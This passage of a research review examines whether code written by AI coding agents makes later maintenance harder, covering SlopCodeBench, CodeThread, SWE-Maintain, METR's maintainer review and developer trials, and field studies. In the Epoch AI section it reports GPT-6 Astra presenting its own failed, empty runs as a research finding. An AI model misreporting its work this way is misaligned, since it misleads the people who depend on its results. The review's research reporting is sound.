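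*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped the commits of seven public projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work that may depend on earlier ones. Agents that score above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38.0% when they worked through the milestones in continuous runs, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they broke existing behaviour faster than they repaired it, and early mistakes spread to dependent tasks.

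### Programs that agents wrote themselves

In both of those benchmarks, human developers had already designed the software. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. One of its 36 problems is a program that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, and later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic repairs, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function at the start must later change code throughout the program.

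Each problem has three to eight such stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196 across all problems. The specifications describe only what the program accepts and returns, so the agent must choose the internal structure. Each checkpoint starts a new session in which the agent has its earlier code but no memory of writing it. Hidden tests check the result, and from the second checkpoint on, they include all tests from earlier checkpoints.

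None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This standard is strict because a mistake left unrepaired at one checkpoint also causes failures at every later one. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the tests of behaviour stated or shown in the specification at 66.8%. Most of the difference comes from edge cases and error handling that the agent has to work out for itself.

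As the programs grew, the share of checkpoints that passed the tests of stated behaviour fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this could be because the features required at later checkpoints are harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents start the later checkpoints from a well-designed program, so their results don't show how much of the decline came from harder features and how much from the agents' earlier code.

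### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each added condition or loop. A function's "mass" is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

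A program with three functions might look like this:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Second | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Third | 3 | 25 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

Only the first function exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 200/235, or 85%. Splitting that function into three, with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, would reduce erosion to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions. People would probably find the new version easier to read. It might not help an agent as much, because in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, splitting large functions sometimes made the agent read code in more places.

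The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, forge, the agent had to build a tool that manages computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a loop that handled seven options separately, each with the same two branches, when one short helper function could have handled them all.

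For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the repositories, while verbosity averaged 44% and 19%, respectively. The repositories contain different programs from the ones the agents wrote, since no human developers solved the same problems. The verbosity patterns may also make human code look better by comparison, because the researchers designed them to catch waste in agents' code.

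Erosion grew by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint in the agents' programs, compared with 0.5 points per sampled commit in a typical repository. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a commit to an established project may change very little. Human code also became more verbose in 68% of the repositories with at least five sampled commits.

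### Whether eroded code is harder to extend

Agents did hardly any worse at the next checkpoint when their programs were more eroded, which suggests that erosion is not a good measure of technical debt. The correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was also weak, at 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both outcomes better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

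These figures give little reason to expect that an agent with a lower erosion score will extend its own code more successfully. They don't prove that structure is unimportant, because simple correlations can miss an effect when the problems differ a lot in difficulty, and the programs went through at most eight checkpoints.

In one experiment, the prompt told agents to avoid a list of bad habits, including huge functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. For GPT-5.5, this lowered average erosion from 49% to 21% and verbosity from 32% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Another prompt, which told agents to plan first, had similar effects. Both prompts made the code cleaner from the start, but in most cases it still got worse about as fast as it did without them. They raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

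The first prompt may have limited its own effect because, at later checkpoints, it also included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages cleaning up old code. The planning prompt included an instruction to refactor, but it didn't stop the decline either. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test a checkpoint devoted entirely to cleanup, which is how many human teams deal with technical debt.

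### Newer models on SlopCodeBench

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is a leaderboard run by a company that helps fund the benchmark. In November 2026 it included these results:

| Model | Reasoning setting | All tests | New tests only | Stated behaviour only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | very high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 70% | 22% |
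| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | very high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | very high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 47% | 24% |

The best result has risen by only three checkpoints, from 29 to 32, which is surprising because the best agents now resolve almost all of the revised public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Agents may have improved much less at extending their own programs than at resolving tasks like those. Alternatively, some hidden tests may check for details that even a careful reader wouldn't infer from the specification, which would lower every model's score. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed the tests for this problem, but OpenAI found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified even after people had screened it.

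Code quality has changed more than success. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 16% is below the 19% average for human repositories. More reasoning also seems to produce cleaner code. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion score was 70% at the medium reasoning setting and 49% at the very high one, where it passed slightly fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompts, which can change erosion as much as the choice of model does.

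### The same issue in human and agent code

SlopCodeBench has no human-written versions of its programs to compare with. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a human comparison using a method called CodeThread, which splits ordinary benchmark tasks into two steps.

In the first step, the functions that a task concerns are stripped to their names and parameters, and an agent rewrites them from a description written by another language model. This produces two versions of the repository, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. In the second step, the agent tries to resolve the benchmark's original issue in each version.

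Patel and colleagues kept a task only if the agent's rewritten functions passed all the regression tests, so that both versions worked equally well by that measure. They also dropped tasks where the rewrite had already fixed the original fault, which may have removed some of the agents' best code from the comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, 186 to 233 of 441 tasks remained, depending on the model.

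The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when agents worked from agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks that remained for all four models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
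| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The Multilingual and FeatBench figures each reflect a difference of only one or two tasks, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The largest reliable drop was GLM's on SWE-bench Pro, where it resolved 34 fewer tasks. Averaged over the models, the drop was larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

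The full results are more convincing than any single entry. Each model attempted each task once with the human code and once with the agent code, and the outcomes differed 454 times. In 64.3% of those cases, the model succeeded only with the human code, and in 35.7% only with the agent code. Models therefore had about 130 fewer successes with the agent code, out of roughly 2,500 attempts on each version, a drop of five percentage points. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split, even allowing for the same tasks recurring across models.

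### Changed checks and error handling

Patel and colleagues then tested whether differences between the human and agent code could predict which version would succeed when only one did. They used four standard maintainability metrics, which measure complexity, nesting and length. None of the differences in the first-step code predicted the outcome. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but the metrics clearly explain little of the gap.

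A change in how the code checks its inputs or handles errors was a better predictor. Among cases where only one version succeeded, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent's functions differed from the developers' in this way (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the human version would otherwise succeed in 58 of 100 such cases, it would succeed in about 72 with such a change.

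In one C project, the developers' function returns zero when an operation fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. The agent's version checks the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. The regression tests didn't catch this difference. The agent left it in place while working on the follow-on issue, and a new test then failed because of it.

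In 262 cases, agents succeeded only with the human version and the agent's functions differed in more than style. A language model traced 54 of these failures (20.6%) to a difference that the agent had introduced in the first step. Many of the others may be due to chance, since agents also succeeded only with the agent code in 162 cases. If random variation between runs caused the same number of the 292 cases where only the human code succeeded, 130 would remain, and the 54 traced failures would be about two-fifths of them.

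Some of the changed checks may come from inaccuracies in the model-written descriptions rather than from the agents' habits. The descriptions include sections on errors and edge cases, and a mistake there could lead an agent to add a check that the original function didn't have.

### Working from the agent's own history

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses complete sequences of real changes. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks each, from 50 public Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests are the same in both attempts.

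Before testing any agents, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' three changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing. They removed the few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if a test for an earlier task fails during an agent's run, the agent's code must be responsible.

Five agent systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made 1,996 paired attempts at later tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from the same code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the loss. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the loss grew to 14.0 points.

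Pan and colleagues then divided the attempts according to whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Attempts | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
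| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the attempts started from code that already failed an earlier test. The scoring explains part of the 21.9-point loss in that group, because an agent had to fix the old failure, which it hadn't been told about, as well as solve the new task. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence that broken code makes new tasks harder.

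In one example, an agent worked on a library that reads patches. The first task was to write a function that accepts a patch as text. The agent's version split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. When a later task required a similar feature elsewhere, the agent found its earlier code and copied the mistake. The same agent solved the later task when it started from the developers' code.

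When the agent's code had passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and the final difference was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt is mainly broken behaviour and that working agent code is as good a starting point as the developers' code. For the new task alone, however, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of two or three points is still possible.

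### Messy code or broken behaviour

CodeThread seems to contradict this conclusion. Its agent code had also passed the regression tests, yet agents did about five points worse with it.

Untested behaviour probably explains part of the disagreement. The C function that hid an error had also passed its tests, so CodeThread's loss includes faults that nobody had detected yet. Such a failure doesn't mean that the code was hard to understand or change. Pan and colleagues describe the same kind of problem, except that here the tests revealed it one step later.

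CodeThread is also more likely to expose these faults because its second task concerns the functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later tasks change a file that an earlier task changed, and 55 of the 200 later tasks are functionally independent of the earlier ones. A hidden fault in one part of the program often won't affect a task in another part.

CodeThread also uses much larger projects than SWE-Maintain, whose repositories have a median of only 1,744 lines of Python. An agent can read most of a program that size. The median developer change in SWE-Maintain affects 17 lines in one file, which leaves little room for an agent's solution to differ from the developers'. In CodeThread, three of the four models had larger drops on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and the agents rewrote an average of 5.5 functions per task in Pro, compared with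 1.6 in Verified. SWE-Maintain's results therefore don't rule out the possibility that awkward but working code makes later changes harder in a large repository.

Differences between the models could matter too. The CodeThread models are older, and neither experiment includes the strongest agents of late 2026. A better agent would leave fewer failures behind, so the 14-point loss would probably shrink. The most successful system in SWE-Maintain solved only 53% of the first tasks, partly because the instructions were short (a median of 24 words).

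Both experiments ran each condition only once. Individual results are therefore unreliable, but the noise should affect both versions equally, so it can't easily explain a consistent difference in averages. Single runs are a bigger problem when looking for causes. Pan and colleagues found no structural property of the agent's code that predicted when that code would make the next task harder, but they had only 36 cases in which it did.

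Together with the weak correlations in SlopCodeBench, the evidence suggests that broken or altered behaviour is the main problem for the next agent. Messy structure may be a smaller problem, or one that appears only after many changes. The paired experiments last two or three steps, far too short to represent years of maintenance. They also test only agents, and people may find the same code much harder to work with.

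### Repositories with few tests

The finding that working agent code causes no disadvantage is of limited use to a project with few tests, because its owners can't easily tell whether the code works. Pan and colleagues could tell by running hidden tests written for each change. Suppose 30 of every 100 agent changes break something. If the project's tests catch 10 of those 30, 90 changes pass and 20 of them are faulty. With thorough tests, almost none of the passing changes would be faulty.

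The overall losses of 5.6 and 14.0 points may therefore be a better guide for such a project. Agents in SWE-Maintain never saw the tests for earlier tasks, so they didn't know what they had broken. In a well-tested project, developers would normally add those tests to the repository, and the next agent could run them and repair the failures. Without those tests, a fault can remain until a user reports it.

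Pan and colleagues sensibly advise teams to keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every agent change. They also suggest that protecting later maintenance doesn't require reviewing agent code for style or structural drift, but one of their own examples is a reason for caution. In a small scheduling library, an agent had to make the code run on Python 3, which lacks the older function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code the developers added later still used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. A reviewer might have noticed that the agent had fixed only part of the file.

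None of the three main experiments used private code. SlopCodeBench uses invented programs, while CodeThread and SWE-Maintain use public projects whose original code the models may have seen in training. That familiarity could make the developers' versions easier to work with and exaggerate the harm from building on agent code. Pan and colleagues argue that such an advantage should also have appeared when the agent's code passed the earlier tests, and it didn't. The CodeThread results also don't fit memorization as the main cause, because the drops were generally larger on SWE-bench Pro, which models have memorized less than SWE-bench Verified. In a private repository, the developers' code would be unfamiliar too, so any part of the gap that comes from memorization should disappear.

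## Reviews by maintainers and trials with developers

Tests check what code does, so they can't show whether the next programmer will find it easy to change. Maintainers judge this when they review a pull request. For example, Django's developers fixed the username fault by changing two patterns, but an agent could instead add a function beside each pattern that checks for a line break. The tests would pass, but a reviewer would probably object to the duplicated logic and ask why the rule isn't in the pattern, where the project usually puts such rules. An agent might also put the check in the registration form. A test that only submits the form would pass, but software that creates accounts another way would still accept the bad username.

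### METR's review of changes that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge agents' changes. Four active maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

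The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which made the review easier for the agents. But the maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks. METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to judge the rest by reading.

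METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. This seems fair, because maintainers also reviewed some failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

Reviewers disagree, and a low acceptance rate could just mean that these four maintainers were strict. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written reference patches for the same tasks. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the highest score to expect from good patches with these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

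On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply the following averages for the five models:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | about 57.6% |
| Maintainers would merge it | about 22.7% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted (22.7/0.68) | about 33.4% |

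The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. In METR's summary, roughly half of such patches would not be merged.

The baseline acceptance rate for human patches is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points in either direction, and METR's published error estimates don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be large at either end of that range, shrinking to about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and growing to about 30 if it were 81%.

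Dividing by the baseline also assumes that the maintainers would reject a good AI patch as often as a good human one. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and accepted them more readily. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low.

### Why the maintainers said no

Reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection. Sometimes it was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. In other cases, they found that the patch broke other code or did not properly fix the reported problem. The gap isn't only a matter of taste, since some patches that passed the tests did not work.

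The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. They accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

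METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success hardly changed the adjusted result, even though this bar is fairly low and about 85% of the human patches reached it. Small complaints about otherwise finished work therefore can't explain the whole gap.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, the differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

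The models had probably also learned these public projects' conventions in training. An agent might break a private repository's conventions more often, especially if they differ between parts of the code.

### What one attempt can show

METR says the study doesn't show a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted one patch and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. The baseline used the final versions of the human patches, so the study compares the agents' first submissions with finished work. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

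The models are also old, and the data can't show whether the gap between acceptance by maintainers and the automated score has widened or narrowed since Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which might suggest that the gap will grow, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

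The difference is still large for anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of work an agent can finish alone. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than its other results because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

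### Developers who extend somebody else's AI-assisted code

A maintainer who rejects a patch for poor quality is predicting that it will cause trouble later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested such a prediction by having human developers extend code that other people had written with or without AI help. In CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, agents built on code written by agents.

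In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application written in Java. Those who liked working with AI assistants used them, and the others worked without them. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the finished solutions to extend without AI. Of the 151 people who completed the experiment, 95% were professional developers and 75 were in the second phase.

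Borg and colleagues found that the kind of code the second group was given made no significant difference to their completion time or to the quality of their final code, measured with CodeScene's CodeHealth score. A further analysis suggested that CodeHealth improved slightly when the first developer habitually used AI, but this result was very uncertain.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75. This gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth. If completion times had a standard deviation of three hours, the experiment would usually detect a two-hour delay but miss a 36-minute one. That shorter delay, repeated on every change, would matter a great deal to a team over several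 years.

The time measurements were also rough. Nearly half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

The analysis includes only people whose solutions passed the acceptance tests, about a third of the 449 who signed up. If one kind of code had made people more likely to give up or fail, the comparison of completion times would not have shown it.

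The result was more striking in the first phase, where the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. But participants weren't randomly assigned in that phase, and the two groups differed in Java experience.

*Echoes of AI* is reassuring about AI-assisted code from late 2024, when developers typically accepted suggestions or chatted with an assistant and stayed closely involved. It provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote and nobody read. The task was also just one extension to one application, so nobody had to work with the code for long.

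### METR's trials of working speed

If reviewers have to correct much of what an agent writes, developers may save less time than benchmark scores suggest. In METR's first randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long it took.

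That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
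| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR believes the real saving was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

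A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose nine of a developer's tasks take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI saves about 20% of the time. If the developer keeps the tenth out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Time became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed when they used AI. A trial that records only hours would miss any effect of these differences on later maintenance.

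METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless states that the newer data suggest a material speed-up. That is a reasonable guess given the direction of the bias, but it relies as much on what developers told METR as on the measured times. The size of the speed-up remains unknown.

One of METR's proposed remedies is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this method. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures the progress between the two models. It also rewarded a faster script, while maintainers have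 to care about readability too.

### The developer's own knowledge of the project

In METR's two developer trials, people worked on projects they already contributed to. Their familiarity with the code didn't bias the comparison, because they had it both with and without AI, but it limits whom the result applies to. A developer who has worked on a project for years may know which file to open before an agent finishes its first search. They may also spend longer correcting the agent's patch, because they notice where it departs from the project's conventions. An agent could save a newcomer more time, because the newcomer would have to do the same searching as the agent.

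This is a plausible explanation for the 2025 slowdown, but the evidence for it is mixed. The new developers in METR's second trial came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If knowledge of an established project were the main obstacle, they might have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller, but with only 10 returning developers, the difference could easily be chance.

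How much an agent helps with a private company's system may depend on whether the original developers still work there. If they do, they may gain little from an agent on small repairs. If they have all left, an agent might save their successors weeks of reading, but nobody could tell whether it had got an unwritten rule wrong.

### Trials inside companies

Companies have run several randomised trials with their own staff. Borg and colleagues summarise these four:

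| Company | Developers | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company | 4,867 | ordinary work for two to eight months | 26% more tasks per week |
| Google | 96 | one realistic task in C++ | 21% faster |
| A multinational company | 51 | ordinary work | no significant difference in activity |
| ANZ Bank | about 100 | programming exercises in Python | 42.3% faster |

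The largest of these trials is good evidence that an assistant can help developers complete more tasks on private code. But the number of finished tasks is a poor measure of maintainability, and the trial's only check on quality was whether the software still built. Builds failed more often with AI at Accenture, but not across all three companies combined. The 42.3% figure from ANZ Bank comes from algorithm exercises, so it is weak evidence about the bank's own systems.

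Experience had no consistent effect. Junior developers gained more than senior developers in the largest trial but less at Google. Google's average speed-up was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the developers' skill and their familiarity with the task.

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial at the multinational company, which combined activity records with surveys and a three-week diary. The records showed no significant change, but 84% of participants reported improvements in their daily work, such as less searching on the web. The trial may have been too small to detect a real change in activity, or people may have enjoyed the tools without getting more done.

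All four trials tested assistants that complete code or answer questions. The best evidence here on agents working in private code is observational. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare how work changed as firms adopted AI at different times. Agents made developers more productive at coding, but reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often led to revisions. As a result, the firms' output rose less than coding productivity did.

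This fits METR's finding that many working patches aren't ready to merge. But the firms chose when to adopt agents and may have changed other things at the same time. Agents' changes may also have gone through more revisions because they were larger or because reviewers were more suspicious of them, not because the code was worse.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

People have judged the newest models in a similar way, though mostly on other kinds of work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

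In that round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have sent back every one of those tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment but set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

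The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Few of these tasks resemble software maintenance, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the newest agents' patches a maintainer would merge. Someone could find that out by repeating METR's study with current models and letting the agents respond to the reviewers' comments.

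## Records and surveys from projects that use coding agents

Most experiments on coding agents last a few hours or a few steps. A project's records of changes, reviews and releases can cover months or years of work on real code, so they could reveal slow damage that an experiment would miss. Few researchers have used them this way. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) notes that most studies focus on immediate productivity or single tasks instead of long-term maintainability.

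Teams in field records choose whether and when to adopt agents rather than being assigned at random, so early adopters may differ from other teams in ways that also affect their code. Researchers often address this by comparing how projects with and without agents change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,400 after it adopts an agent, while similar projects without agents go from 1,000 to 1,100. Researchers using this method would attribute the extra growth, 1,400/1,100 or 27%, to the agent. The comparison removes any lasting difference between the projects. But if the team also hired three inexperienced programmers in the month it adopted the agent, the effect of their code would be wrongly attributed to the agent too.

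### Complexity after projects adopt agents

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied whether agents do less harm in projects that give them written instructions. They first graded 441 private repositories from 27 companies on a scale based on the files that teams commit to guide AI tools. The lowest level, with 294 repositories, has no such files. The next has rules, settings or coding standards, and the higher levels add named agents, reusable commands and workflows that coordinate several agents. Teams never changed 73.8% of these guidance files after the first version.

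The results on code quality come from public projects. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied their scale to 509 repositories that had adopted agents. They used an existing comparison between these repositories and similar ones that had not adopted agents. The main analysis covers the roughly 400 projects in which an agent was the first AI tool. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting agents.

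| Measure | Without committed instructions | With committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |

Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with every condition or loop, and rises more when one is nested inside another. SonarQube, the tool that measured it, normally reports the total for a whole program, so the score can rise simply because the program gets longer. Size probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, though, since the projects with instructions added more lines.

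*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite, also found that complexity increased in open-source projects after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Complexity rose by 41% and warnings by 30%. Both increases lasted, while the gain in speed was temporary.

It is less clear how much harm a 53% rise in complexity does. In SlopCodeBench, a similar measure hardly predicted whether an agent could extend its own program. People may find more complex code harder to work with, but the records cover only six months after adoption and don't show how long later changes took them.

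### Whether the instructions made the difference

Each group's increase is statistically significant, but the gap between 53% and 27% probably isn't. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the two effects are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.187 has a standard error of √(0.118² + 0.077²), or about 0.14, which gives a margin of error of about 0.28. The true margin may be somewhat smaller because both groups share the same comparison projects.

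Timing is another problem. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions, or about seven, had committed any before the month they adopted an agent. The rest did so that month or later. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have written instructions because the agent was already causing trouble, which would make the instructions look less useful than they are. But timing could also make instructions look more useful than they are, because a team that writes them months after adopting an agent is evidently still paying attention to how the agent works and may also be reviewing the agent's changes carefully.

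The projects with instructions were also more established. Across the whole sample, they had a median of 174 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for the others. Difference-in-differences accounts for a team that has always written simple code, but not for one that starts rejecting convoluted patches once an agent begins to submit them. Such a team might see less added complexity even if its agent ignored every instruction. It might also pay for a better model, and the records don't show whether it did.

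Still, instructions could plausibly help. In Arman and Molybog's small experiment, an agent that otherwise failed succeeded when it was given a description containing a rule that was missing from the code. Given that result, a few pages of rules take little enough effort to be worth trying, but these records are weak evidence that the rules would halve the growth in complexity.

### Results that differ by measure and by agent

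*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) examines 151 Java repositories, about half of which had adopted agents. Agents appear to have improved the code, since the density of architectural smells was 6.7% lower after adoption (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 11.0%). These smells are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as two components that each need the other to work.

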